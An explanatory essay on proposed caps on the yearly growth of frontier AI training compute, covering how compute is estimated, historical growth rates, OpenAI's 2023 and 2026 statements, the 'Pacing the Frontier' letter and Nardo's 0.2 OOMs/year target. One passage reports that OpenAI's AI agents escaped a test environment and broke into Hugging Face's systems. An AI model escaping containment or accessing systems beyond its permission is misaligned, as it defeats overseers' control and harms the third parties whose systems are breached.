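# Caps on the annual growth of frontier AI training compute

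## What a growth cap is and how fast training compute grows

A growth cap on AI training is a rule that lets the largest permitted training run grow by at most a set factor each year, measured by the number of arithmetic operations used in training. OpenAI suggested a limit of this kind in February 2023, and a few writers have since proposed specific numbers. No such cap is known to be in force anywhere, so claims about its effects rest on modeling and on the record of how training has grown without one.

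Compute attracts this attention because developers have made much of their progress by using more of it. Epoch AI, a non-profit institute that keeps the main public database of AI models, estimated in 2024 that larger scale accounted for about two-thirds of the improvement in language models over the previous decade. Compute is also easier to measure than most other properties of a model, though harder than it first looks.

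### Counting the arithmetic

A language model consists of parameters, which are numbers that training adjusts as the model processes text in tokens (words or pieces of words). Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used in training, usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) distinguishes this total from a computer's speed, which is measured in FLOP per second (FLOP/s). An Nvidia A100 chip running at its rated speed of 312 trillion FLOP/s performs about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week.

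For a dense model, meaning one that uses all its parameters on every token, a short formula gives a good estimate:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The six in the formula is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. When the model processes a token, each parameter takes part in two operations, one multiplication and one addition. Working backwards to find out how to adjust each parameter takes about twice as many, or four more. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), OpenAI's paper on GPT-3, used this method and ignored the attention operation because it typically took less than 10% of the total. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens, so the formula gives 3.15 × 10^23 FLOP. The table of models in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) lists 3.14 × 10^23.

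Many newer models are mixtures of experts, which send each token through only some of their parameters. For these models, *UberWeb* (2026) counts only the parameters active on each token. A mixture with more parameters than a dense model can therefore stay within a compute limit that the dense model would exceed.

Training compute can also be estimated from the hardware, and the two methods can be compared for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, a dense model released in July 2024. Meta's report, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), gives the training compute as 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. The formula gives 3.6 × 10^25, using the figure of 15 trillion tokens in *A Comprehensive Overview of Large Language Models* (2023). According to Epoch AI, the run used 16,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 72 days, and each chip can do about 10^15 FLOP/s at the precision Meta used. At full speed, they would have performed about 10^26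 FLOP, so they evidently averaged a little under 40% of their rated speed on useful training work. An inspector who knew only the number of chips and the dates would have to guess that percentage.

Outsiders' estimates are usually much rougher than this example suggests, because most leading developers don't publish the details that Meta did. Epoch AI labels the figures in its database as accurate to within a factor of 3, 10 or 30. Under a cap that let runs double each year, an error of a factor of 3 would equal about nineteen months of permitted growth, so a cap would have to rely on the developers' own records.

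A cap would also need to specify which computation counts. Developers start with pre-training, a long run over a mass of text, and follow it with post-training, which includes fine-tuning on chosen examples and reinforcement learning, where the model earns rewards for good answers. Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training. They argued that scaling laws (fitted formulas relating performance to compute, size and data) describe pre-training, and that fine-tuning usually added only about 1% to the total. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* confirms that most published estimates cover only the final pre-training run, whereas the EU's AI Act also counts fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data. The 1% argument is now out of date. *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an article in the AI news publication Transformer, reported that by autumn 2025 the cost of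 effective post-training was becoming comparable to that of pre-training. A cap on pre-training alone would therefore miss a large and growing part of training.

### The rule as a formula

With the unit settled, the rule fits on one line:

C_max(t) = C_0 × g^(t − t_0)

Here C_max(t) is the largest training run, in FLOP, that the rule permits at time t. The baseline consists of the rule's start date, t_0, and the limit on that date, C_0. The limit is multiplied by the growth factor g each year, and t − t_0 is the time elapsed in years. If the baseline is 5 × 10^26 FLOP at the start of 2027 and g is 2, the limit reaches 10^27 FLOP at the start of 2028 and about 2.8 × 10^27 FLOP in the middle of 2029. Regulators could instead raise the limit in yearly steps by counting only whole years.

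Writers on AI state growth as an annual factor (g), as orders of magnitude (OOMs, factors of ten) per year, or as a doubling time. The number of OOMs per year is the base-10 logarithm of g, and the doubling time in months is 12 × 0.301 divided by that logarithm. The table shows these conversions for four growth factors. Its last column starts from 5 × 10^26 FLOP, roughly the size of the largest run with a published estimate.

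| Growth factor g | OOMs a year | Doubling time | Multiple after five years | Limit after five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.37 | 0.14 | 26 months | about 5 | 2.4 × 10^27 FLOP |
| 1.58 | 0.20 | 18 months | 10 | 5 × 10^27 FLOP |
| 2 | 0.30 | 12 months | 32 | 1.6 × 10^28 FLOP |
| 4.5 | 0.65 | 5.5 months | about 1,800 | 9 × 10^29 FLOP |

Small differences in g compound quickly, but the baseline, C_0, also matters. If regulators set C_0 at ten times the largest existing run and let the cap double each year, while developers kept growing their runs fivefold a year, the cap would constrain nobody for the first two and a half years.

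### How fast the largest runs have grown

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a dashboard with figures from November 2026, estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown by a factor of 5 a year since 2020. This equals 0.7 orders of magnitude a year, or a doubling every 5.2 months. Epoch's summary of its findings gives a 90% confidence interval of 4 to 6 times a year. The uncertainty compounds, so over five years compute would grow by a factor of about 1,000 at the low end of the interval and nearly 7,800 at the high end.

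The range of "4 to 5 times a year" that many writers still quote comes from Epoch AI's 2024 analysis, which covered models from 2010 to May 2024. It found that training compute grew 4.1 times a year for notable models. For frontier models, defined as the ten largest by compute at the time of release, growth slowed to about 4.2 times a year after 2018. Leading language models grew at about 5 times a year from mid-2020. These rates depend partly on which models are included. The analysis left out AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, two game-playing systems that used exceptional amounts of compute for their day. Including them lowers the frontier rate after 2018 to 3.3 times a year. A proposal to set g at a fraction of the trend therefore has to specify which models and years the trend covers.

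Estimates for individual models show much the same growth. Epoch's estimates rise from 3 × 10^23 FLOP for GPT-3 in May 2020 to 2 × 10^25 for GPT-4 in March 2023 and 5 × 10^25 for Google's Gemini Ultra in December 2023. Grok 3, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in February 2025, was the first model that Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) put above 10^26. The largest known run in Epoch AI's summary of September 2026 is xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. From GPT-3 to Grok 4, the record grew by a factor of about 4.3 a year. Compute figures for the leading 2026 models are missing, so larger runs may well have taken place since.

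Not every flagship model follows the trend. Earlier GPT releases each used roughly a hundred times the compute of the one before, and continuing that pattern would have put GPT-5 at about 10^27 FLOP. OpenAI instead trained it with less compute than GPT-4.5. In autumn 2025 Josh You, an analyst at Epoch, told Transformer that he did not expect a new pre-training run of 10^27 FLOP until 2027.

Training compute has grown because developers have used more chips in each run, trained for longer and used faster chips. Epoch AI found that, from 2018 onwards, the number of chips grew by a factor of 1.69 a year, the length of runs by 1.53 and the speed of the hardware by 1.41. These factors multiply to about 3.6, somewhat below the 4.2 that Epoch AI found when it measured compute directly. It attributes the gap to models for which some of these figures are missing.

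The same growth can also be split into growth in spending and growth in chip performance per dollar. According to the dashboard, training costs grow by a factor of 3.5 a year and chip performance per dollar by a factor of 1.49, which multiply to close to 5, so most of the growth comes from spending. If performance per dollar keeps improving at that rate, a developer with a flat budget could still increase the compute in its largest run by about half each year. A cap of 1.58 would allow little more than that, and a cap of 1.37 would force the developer to spend less on its largest run every year. These comparisons are rough because the two measurements cover different periods.

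Run length is the component of compute growth most likely to stop increasing. Chips and methods keep improving, so past some point a developer does better to start a run later than to keep an old one going. Epoch AI puts that point at about nine months and expects frontier runs to reach it around May 2027, with an interval from August 2025 to September 2029. After that, growth would have to come from computing power. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* (2025) puts growth in the computing power behind frontier runs at about 2.4 times a year, compared with 2.3 times for the world's stock of Nvidia chips.

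If growth did fall to 2.4 times a year without a cap, a cap of 2 would be much less restrictive than the historical rate of 5 suggests. After five years, the uncapped run would be about 80 times the starting size and the capped one 32 times. I would not rely too heavily on this slowdown, because developers have ways to keep compute growing faster.

Developers can build clusters sooner or spread one run over several sites, as Google did for Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI did for GPT-4.5. They can also take a larger share of the world's chips, and Epoch AI observes that a great deal of AI compute is still outside the top developers' hands. In an earlier study of physical limits, Epoch AI judged that runs of 2 × 10^29 FLOP would likely be feasible by the end of the decade, and that electric power would be the first limit developers reach. To get from Grok 4 to a run of that size, training compute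 would have to grow by a factor of three to four each year.

### What a limit could act on

The formula above applies to the largest single run, which is the narrowest possible target. Few companies train at that scale, and each run has a start, an end and a total amount of compute. But this target excludes a lot of compute, including experiments. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI probably used more compute to develop GPT-5 than GPT-4.5 once experiments are included, even though the final run was smaller, so a cap on single runs would have counted this as a decrease.

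A limit on R&D compute would cover those experiments, along with data generation and every training run, and leave out only the compute that serves customers. That boundary would be hard to enforce because the same chips can run experiments in the morning and answer customers' questions in the afternoon, so a regulator would have to know what each chip was doing. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute five leading developers use for research, training and inference (running finished models), but it makes these estimates from outside the companies.

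Regulators could avoid that boundary by limiting the compute stock, the total capacity of the AI chips that exist or that one developer holds. Chips are physical objects made and sold by a few firms, and their capacity is measured as a rate, in FLOP/s, or as a number of H100 equivalents. According to the dashboard, the computing power of chips sold each quarter is growing by a factor of 2.5 a year. A limit on the stock would affect many more people than limits on the other targets, since it would also restrict the chips that hospitals, banks and ordinary chatbot users depend on.

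The remaining target is measured capability, which is closest to what most advocates of a limit care about. The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score, has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, and a rule could in principle allow a set number of points a year. Heim and Koessler accept that capability tracks risk better than compute does. But capability is much harder to measure, and nobody can test a model before training it, whereas compute can be estimated in advance. However, algorithmic efficiency improves, so the same number of FLOP produces a more capable model each year. Effective compute, which multiplies training compute by the gain in efficiency, is meant to correct for this, but that gain is also hard to measure.

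### Ceilings and reporting thresholds

A ceiling is a limit that does not rise automatically, which in the formula means g equals 1. It becomes stricter relative to developers' plans every year, while a growth cap allows some growth every year.

Unlike both of these, the compute numbers already in law are thresholds that trigger duties. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses systemic risk. Its provider must notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. By the estimates above, GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 405B exceed this threshold, and the Act does not forbid training a model with a thousand times as much compute. The European Commission's *General FAQ* gives a lower figure of 10^23 FLOP, which only helps to identify which models count as general-purpose.

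In the United States, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 required developers to notify the government of models trained with more than 10^26 operations and to share safety test results. President Trump revoked it on taking office. California's legislature passed SB 1047, which also set a compute threshold, but the governor vetoed it.

A fixed threshold covers more models as training compute grows. In 2025, Epoch AI projected around 30 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030, with low and high scenarios of 61 and 528 for 2030. Under a reporting rule, this growth mostly adds paperwork, and regulators can raise the threshold, whereas a ceiling at the same level would prohibit all of these models.

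Someone can support compute thresholds without supporting a growth cap. Heim and Koessler defend compute as an inexpensive first filter for finding models that deserve a closer look, but argue that it generally should not determine by itself which safeguards a developer must adopt. Under their scheme, the developer of a harmless model above the threshold would have to run some tests and fill in some forms. A growth cap would stop the developer from training that model, and would still allow a dangerous model just below the limit.

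## OpenAI's 2023 suggestion and its reception

In February 2023, OpenAI suggested a growth cap in *Planning for AGI and beyond*, a statement of how it meant to approach artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defined as AI systems generally smarter than humans. It wrote that "at some point" it might be important for outsiders to review a system before its training starts, and for the leading projects to agree to "limit the rate of growth of compute used for creating new models". The document contains nothing more about the limit.

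### From compute to capability

Read plainly, the sentence describes a voluntary agreement among the leading developers to limit how fast their compute grows, so their training runs could keep getting larger. It is less clear which compute would count, because "compute used for creating new models" could mean the largest training run or all R&D compute. That choice would decide whether GPT-5 counted as growth over GPT-4.5.

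OpenAI was more tentative about limiting compute growth than about the measures it listed alongside it. It qualified the suggestion with "at some point" and "may", and did not promise more detail. By contrast, it called independent audits before release important, promised more detail on them later that year, and wanted governments to have insight into training runs above a certain scale.

OpenAI also gave no reason for the suggestion, though readers can infer one from the rest of the document. OpenAI argued that a gradual transition to AGI would give people and institutions time to adapt, and that a slower takeoff (the period in which AI rapidly becomes far more capable) would be easier to make safe. It expected that developers would probably need to coordinate to slow down "at critical junctures". A growth cap would make the transition more gradual, but it would apply every year, not just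 at critical junctures, and OpenAI did not explain how the two ideas fit together.

In May 2023, OpenAI published *Governance of superintelligence*, by chief executive Sam Altman and his co-founders Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever. It concerned superintelligence, meaning systems dramatically more capable than even AGI. They wrote that "some degree of coordination" among the leading developers was needed, and gave two examples of how to arrange it. Major governments could set up a joint project that existing efforts would join, or everyone could agree, with the backing of a new international organization, that growth in frontier capability should be "limited to a certain rate per year".

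The limit had thus moved from compute to capability, but compute could still help determine which developers came under the new organization. Tracking compute and energy use could also make the scheme workable. OpenAI compared this organization to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities.

The change made the proposal harder to apply. A regulator with a growth factor and a baseline could convert the February version into a limit in FLOP. Applying the May version would require measuring capability, which is difficult, especially before training.

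Neither text gives a growth factor, a baseline, a start date or an event that would trigger the limit. The February version also names no enforcer, while the May version relies on the proposed organization, which could inspect systems, require audits, test compliance with safety standards and restrict deployment. That list of powers ends in "etc." and doesn't mention stopping a training run.

"Governance of superintelligence", the May post, also argued that stopping superintelligence altogether would be risky and difficult. Because the potential benefits are enormous, the cost of building it falls every year and the number of developers is rising, a ban would require "something like a global surveillance regime". The same trends would affect a growth cap. Regulators might have only a handful of companies to watch at first, but more developers would be able to exceed the limit as costs fell.

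### "That point is now"

The first prominent reply came within a month. *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from technology, quoted OpenAI's sentence on compute and replied, "We agree. That point is now." The signatories called on all AI labs to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the labs did not do so quickly.

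The letter gave a date and an enforcer, which OpenAI had not, but it asked for a temporary ceiling at GPT-4's level, whereas OpenAI had suggested slower growth. The signatories also didn't say how to measure whether a system was "more powerful" than GPT-4. Altman responded that the letter missed most of the technical nuance about where a pause was needed.

Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, was more concerned with whether OpenAI would ever act. *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"* (Alexander, 2023) compared the February document to a statement in which ExxonMobil promises to do everything environmentalists want once climate change becomes a real threat. A reader would wonder whether there is a single, obvious moment when that happens, and whether an oil company would ever admit that it had come. Alexander wrote that OpenAI was likewise promising to do everything right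 "at some indefinite point".

He found the promise more believable from OpenAI than he would from an oil company, because there are real arguments for moving fast now and slowing down later. One argument, he guessed, is that if researchers find the easy improvements in algorithms now, compute becomes the scarce input, and compute grows slowly and conspicuously. A developer that has just spent $100 million on computers will need some time to raise $1 billion, and people will notice the order. If those improvements remain undiscovered, a fairly capable AI could find them and improve itself quickly on the hardware it already has.

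This argument was Alexander's reconstruction and does not appear in OpenAI's document. It still matters for whether a growth cap would work, because limiting compute holds back capability only to the extent that better algorithms can't make up for the missing compute.

Alexander was skeptical of the case for delay. Companies that thought they had built a lead soon lost it, and the plan required companies that were then racing to become "model citizens" when the stakes rose. He also doubted that OpenAI was following its own advice on gradual change. It had released ChatGPT in November 2022, helped Microsoft launch a chatbot in February and planned to announce GPT-4 within months, which left society little time to adapt to any of them.

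Alexander proposed firmer trigger-action plans, which would state in advance which events would activate a commitment and what the company would then do. He was discussing another OpenAI promise, to stop competing with a safety-conscious project that came close to AGI first, but the sentence about compute growth lacks such a plan too. Alexander quoted that sentence without discussing the growth limit, and guessed that the passage referred to a new project for testing models' safety. Overall, he considered the document a partial win and said critics should hold OpenAI to it.

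The May text divided readers in much the same way. In one forum discussion, a commenter defended OpenAI by citing the line about yearly capability growth as an explicit call to slow AI progress. They believed the company was sincerely trying to create conditions in which it could slow down without making the outcome worse. Another commenter asked why OpenAI would support an international limit without also promising to seek one with other labs in the meantime. This commenter misremembered the limit as one on compute growth, a sign that readers had already begun to conflate the two proposals. The question was still a good one, because OpenAI had suggested that companies could voluntarily adopt some of a future agency's requirements but had not offered to start with the growth limit.

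No such agreement is known to have followed. Epoch AI estimates that the largest known training run grew about 25-fold between GPT-4 in March 2023 and Grok 4 in July 2025, or roughly fourfold a year. Elon Musk, whose company trained Grok 4, had signed the pause letter, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Joins Anthropic in Call for International AI Watchdog*. The growth in training runs bears out Alexander's worry that a commitment with no trigger would not restrain anyone, though it doesn't show that OpenAI broke a promise, because OpenAI's wording didn't commit it to anything.

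### Slowing down "when needed"

OpenAI discussed slowing AI development again in several posts between November 2025 and September 2026. The posts covered here tie a slowdown to risk and to whether safeguards are keeping up. None of them repeats the 2023 proposal to limit the growth of compute or proposes a yearly limit on capability growth.

In *AI progress and recommendations* (November 2025), OpenAI left open whether the whole field should slow down as it approached recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which AI systems build more capable successors that then do the same. The company wrote that safety research could help the world decide. Tying the question to RSI gave at least a rough indication of when it would become pressing. For the present, OpenAI recommended shared safety principles among the leading labs and minimal additional regulation for most developers and most uses of existing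 AI.

OpenAI went further on 8 June 2026, when Altman and Jakub Pachocki, its chief scientist, called in *Built for broad benefit* (Altman and Pachocki, 2026) for an international organization that would make coordinated action possible, "including slowing frontier development when needed". The organization resembles the one proposed in May 2023, but Altman and Pachocki left out the yearly rate and did not say who would decide that slowing was needed or on what evidence. On 4 June, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, had called for a globally coordinated way to pause.

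In the same post, Altman and Pachocki set a goal of building an automated AI researcher, and said that by March 2028 AI systems might be doing a significant fraction of OpenAI's research. The Decoder's *OpenAI says entirely automating everything is not the future we want* found the call for a possible slowdown to be in tension with these ambitions. The two are compatible if OpenAI would slow down only together with its rivals, but a joint slowdown would depend heavily on an organization that does not exist.

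Altman returned to international coordination in a *Financial Times* op-ed on 1 July. SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026) reported that he proposed a forum that would set standards, analyze capabilities and risks, and make the technology available to countries and companies that followed the rules. Access would give them a reason to join, which was missing from the 2023 texts.

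### The "Pacing the Frontier" letter

Later in July, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A week later, on 28 July, employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other AI companies published an open letter titled "Pacing the Frontier". It had more than 1,100 signatures at launch, and Simon Willison, a software developer who blogs about AI, later counted 1,324.

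The signatories warned that automated AI research might accelerate progress beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. They wrote that society might need "the option to buy time", that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone, and that the world lacks the tools to pace the whole frontier. They asked the U.S. government to support an international effort to develop those technical and governmental tools.

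The letter's signatories did not ask for an immediate slowdown. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had spoken to many of them, said they didn't want a pause but did want the option of one (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). The letter has no compute limit, growth factor or trigger. The signatories may have had a growth cap in mind, or other tools such as a ceiling or mandatory safety tests, so a signature is not evidence of support for a growth cap.

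This breadth helped attract signatures, since people could sign without agreeing on how large the risks were or whether it was time to act. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, praised the organizers for separating preparation from action and for choosing "pacing" over "pause" or "shutdown". The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, Pachocki, and Sutskever, who had co-written the May 2023 text and since left OpenAI. By the first evening, 9.8% of employees at Anthropic, 3.3% at OpenAI and 1.9% at Google and its AI lab DeepMind had signed, according to a tally Mowshowitz reproduced that was based on LinkedIn headcounts. Signatures from xAI were conspicuously missing.

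Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit concerned with extinction risk from AI, thought the letter too soft. He was glad that the signatories admitted society might need to buy time, but objected that words such as "pace" and "emerging risks" hid the scale of the danger. He would have asked for an option to stop before automated research got out of control. Mowshowitz also preferred that wording, but thought many fewer people would have signed a letter that said "stop". He also relayed policy researcher Tim Fist's criticism that the letter doesn't specify what form an intervention would take, which is a more serious problem than the wording for anyone trying to design a growth cap.

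OpenAI endorsed the letter as a company, and Altman said it had helped shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). In its endorsement, more than three years after the February 2023 document, OpenAI still placed the need for restraint "at some point in the future," when AI development might accelerate so much that the world would need to pace it.

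### Slowing down alone

In August OpenAI slowed some of its own training. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cited the Hugging Face incident and early evidence that its forthcoming model Astra might reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in the company's Preparedness Framework. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. As of 18 August it was also holding back its largest planned reinforcement learning run while it tested its safeguards on smaller runs.

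Of the steps OpenAI reported in this period, holding back that run came closest to limiting the growth of training compute. The company also said that its new security measures had brought "great cost and delays" to its research. But OpenAI alone decided to hold back the run, and it could reverse that decision without anyone else's agreement. The delay was to last until the company had more evidence that its models were behaving as intended, and OpenAI set no limit on how much larger the next run could be.

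On 6 September, Pachocki (2026) turned that approach into a general principle in *An Alien Mind*. He wrote that no lab had solved alignment (making AI systems act as people intend) and monitoring well enough to keep "responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". He hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become common until developers shared safety standards. He wanted these standards to eventually become mandatory, with outside auditors, government agencies or international bodies enforcing them.

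In his essay, Pachocki attributed progress in AI mainly to growing computing power, and thought that even better algorithms tended to come from access to more compute. Yet he proposed that scaling "has to be constrained by our confidence in safety", and did not revive the compute proposal. His limit could be much stricter or much looser than a growth cap. If safety research stalled, a cap of 2 would still let the largest run double every year, while Pachocki's rule would stop it growing. If safety research went well, his rule might allow a fivefold increase that the cap would forbid. His rule follows the risk more closely, but somebody has to judge how much confidence is enough, and a developer in a race has reasons to be lenient.

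Pachocki also acknowledged the argument for continuing to train smarter models quickly because defenders will need them against other people's AI. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, called this reasoning circular, since the proposed remedy for the dangers of powerful AI is more powerful AI. Pachocki added that the need for defense must not become an excuse for recklessness, but he gave no test for telling the two apart.

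OpenAI took a similar policy position three days later. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Chris Lehane (2026), the company's chief global affairs officer, called for mandatory national regulation based on capability and international standards on when development should slow or stop. He added that if developers could not meet the safety standards without slowing capability growth, the standards should come first.

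By then some legislators wanted the developers to reach an agreement among themselves, much as OpenAI had suggested in February 2023. In early September, a group of New York state lawmakers issued a statement calling on all frontier labs to immediately establish a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework" that the labs would negotiate jointly and third parties could verify (New York State Assembly, 2026). Lehane offered to work with other labs on voluntary standards, with or without government support, but he wrote that monitoring was the most urgent place to start.

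## The case for a fixed growth factor

Pachocki's rule and Lehane's standards both require someone to judge repeatedly whether developers can safely go further. A growth factor announced in advance replaces most of those judgments with arithmetic. Once governments or developers agree on g, a baseline and a way of counting compute, anyone can calculate the limit for any future date. Inspectors would still have to measure each run, but they wouldn't have to decide how dangerous it was.

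A fixed growth factor is harder for labs to weaken than a limit based on safety. A lab that wants to exceed a safety-based limit can argue that its model is safe, and it will usually know more about the model than the regulator does. With a fixed factor, it can argue only about the FLOP count. The same limit also applies to every developer, so each one knows how large its rivals' biggest runs can be. This might ease the fear of falling behind that keeps labs racing.

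A fixed growth factor would also help investors plan. Data centers take years to build, and with g at 1.58 a developer would know that the largest permitted run three years from now will be about four times the size of today's. According to Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*, uncertain returns already lead investors to build in steps, checking how a product does before paying for the next expansion. Investors still wouldn't know how well the next model would sell, but a published schedule would let them plan around the rule if they expected it to last. Governments, however, have changed course on AI quickly. President Biden's reporting requirement for large models lasted less than fifteen months.

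### A 2°C target for AI

*The 0.2 OOMs/year target* (Nardo, 2023), posted on the AI Alignment Forum in the same month as the pause letter, proposed that humanity keep the growth of training runs below 0.2 orders of magnitude a year from 2020 until 2050. The largest run could then grow by up to 58% a year, or a hundredfold each decade. Nardo credited the figure to Jaime Sevilla, the director of Epoch AI, who had suggested it in private correspondence. Sevilla does not seem to have published his reasons for it.

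Nardo took the idea of a shared number from the Paris Agreement, in which governments agreed to hold global warming to "well below 2°C" above pre-industrial levels. According to Nardo, the 2°C target gave the climate movement a clear and measurable goal, a sense of urgency and common knowledge of what everyone was aiming for. People could support it while disagreeing about carbon taxes or nuclear power. Nardo therefore attached no policy or official justification to the AI target, so that people with different reasons for slowing AI could all support it.

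The analogy between a compute target and the 2°C target is weaker than it looks. Temperature is the outcome that climate policy tries to control, whereas training compute is one cause of the outcome that worries people, which makes it more like emissions. People who accept the 2°C target can still choose how to meet it, but a compute target already specifies the method, so those who would rather regulate capability or require safety tests have little reason to join.

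Nardo's reason for going slowly was that the economy needs five to ten years to absorb a shock on the scale of ChatGPT. A follow-up post, *AI Summer Harvest*, compared labs to farmers, who gain nothing by sowing faster than they can harvest. This assumes that each generation of AI needs its own period of adjustment. But companies can skip a generation and adopt the newest model, and a better model may be useful to them right away.

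### Testing the schedule

In the notation used earlier, Nardo set the baseline C_0 at 10^24 FLOP and the start date t_0 at 1 January 2022. The limit in any year is then:

log10(limit in FLOP) = 24 + 0.2 × (year − 2022)

The limit is 1.6 × 10^24 FLOP for 2023 and 4 × 10^24 for 2025. It reaches 10^25 in 2027, 10^26 in 2032, 10^27 in 2037 and 4 × 10^29 in 2050, the last year in Nardo's table.

The next table applies the formula to some actual and possible runs. The compute figure for Grok 3 and the projection for 2026 come from *Slowdown After 2028*, a forum post on the supply of compute. The post projected that OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, would have enough chips in 2026 for a run of 4 × 10^27 FLOP. The last row uses the run that Epoch AI, in *Can AI scaling continue through 2030*, judged likely to be feasible by 2030.

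| Training run | Compute (FLOP) | Released or feasible | Permitted by the schedule | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 2.8 × 10^25 | March 2023 | March 2029 | 6 years |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8 × 10^25 | July 2024 | late 2029 | 5 years |
| Grok 3 | 3 × 10^26 | February 2025 | mid-2034 | 9 years |
| Grok 4 | 5 × 10^26 | July 2025 | mid-2035 | 10 years |
| Projected limit of the Abilene site | 4 × 10^27 | 2026 | start of 2040 | 14 years |
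| Epoch AI's feasible run | 2 × 10^29 | 2030 | mid-2048 | 18 years |

The delay gets longer over time because training compute would grow faster without the cap than the schedule allows. If it would grow fivefold a year without a cap, one year's growth takes three and a half years under the schedule. Nardo assumed slower growth of 0.5 orders of magnitude a year, a factor of about 3.2, and calculated that the cap would spread ten years' growth over 25 years. At a factor of 5, the same calculation gives 35 years.

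These dates depend on the compute estimate and on how often the limit rises. Nardo's date for GPT-4, 29 March 2029, assumes that training it took 2.8 × 10^25 FLOP. With Epoch AI's figure of 2 × 10^25, the model would become legal in mid-2028. If the limit instead rises once a year, as in Nardo's table, it stays at 2.5 × 10^25 throughout 2029, and a model of 2.8 × 10^25 would not be legal until January 2030. The rule would have to specify details like these in advance.

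Growth of 58% a year is still fast by the standards of other industries. Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030* gives peak growth rates of 50% a year for solar installations, between 2001 and 2010, and 100% a year for mobile phone adoption in the 1980s. The schedule is strict mainly because AI training has grown much faster than either, and because Nardo started it from a low baseline.

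### The effective training footprint

Nardo deliberately left the target's wording vague about how to measure growth, but suggested a measure called the effective training footprint. A model with random starting parameters has a footprint of zero, and training adds every FLOP it uses. A model made by further training an existing one, through fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, starts with the earlier model's footprint. If a developer combines several models into one system, their footprints add up, so a language model of 10^24 FLOP joined to an image model of 3 × 10^23 FLOP would count as 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP.

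These rules close the loophole left by counting only pre-training. They also require the repeated measurement that Heim and Koessler wanted to avoid when they recommended leaving fine-tuning out. A developer whose pre-training run used the whole allowance could not fine-tune the model until the limit rose, though at 58% a year it would rise by about 4% in a month. One gap remains. A model inherits a footprint only from the parameters it starts with, so a developer could train a small model from scratch on a larger model's answers without counting the larger model's compute.

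The final rule adjusts for better algorithms. If a major innovation cuts the compute needed for a given test score by a factor of r, the rule multiplies the footprint of every model that uses the innovation by r. The footprint therefore measures effective compute, which changes the proposal much more than Nardo's short description suggests.

Barnett (2025), a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, estimates that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of about 3 each year. If the footprint counted all of that gain, a developer whose footprint could grow by a factor of only 1.58 a year would have to cut its actual FLOP by almost half every year. By 2032, the limit of 10^26 would allow only about 1.7 × 10^21 actual FLOP, less than a hundredth of what GPT-3 used. Actual training compute could grow only if the innovations that regulators counted as "major"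 improved efficiency by less than 58% a year.

Without the correction, the cap would be far looser. GPT-4's training compute was about 16 times the schedule's limit when OpenAI released the model. If the limit rose by a factor of 1.58 each year while the compute needed to match GPT-4 fell threefold, a developer could have legally built an equally capable model in a little under two years, around the start of 2025. Barnett notes that algorithmic progress depends on compute for experiments, so a broader limit might have slowed it. Even so, the vague wording meant to unite people lets them endorse two very different policies, one that roughly halves the largest run each year and one that would have delayed GPT-4's capabilities by about two years.

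### Objections and replies

Several readers of *The 0.2 OOMs/year target* liked having a concrete number, but some found this one hard to read. One suggested replacing "0.2 OOMs" with a plain percentage such as 50%, and another did not know what OOM meant. The post originally gave the doubling time as 8 months instead of 18, until a commenter corrected it.

One commenter raised the more basic question of why the limit should rise automatically. They thought that pushing GPT-4 back to 2029 would be a good slowdown, but wondered whether the steady increase afterwards was meant to relieve pressure, to reach AGI within our lifetimes or to look reasonable to policymakers. They preferred a moratorium that would last until understanding of AI had measurably improved, and pointed out that climate targets do not include a fixed rise in temperature per decade. Nardo answered that the target would amount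 to a moratorium until 2029 because GPT-4 had overshot it, but gave no reason in that reply for ending the moratorium then if AI is no better understood.

The discussion under *AI Summer Harvest* produced a better argument for steady growth. A critic of freezes worried that chips would accumulate and improve while training was paused, so that hundreds or thousands of groups, rather than a handful, could train powerful systems once the freeze ended. Some behavior also appears only in larger models, so researchers can't study it until someone trains one. Nardo responded that growth of 0.2 orders of magnitude a year would give the slow, continuous development the critic wanted. The critic found this sensible but worried that a fixed slow rate might take too long to produce transformative AI.

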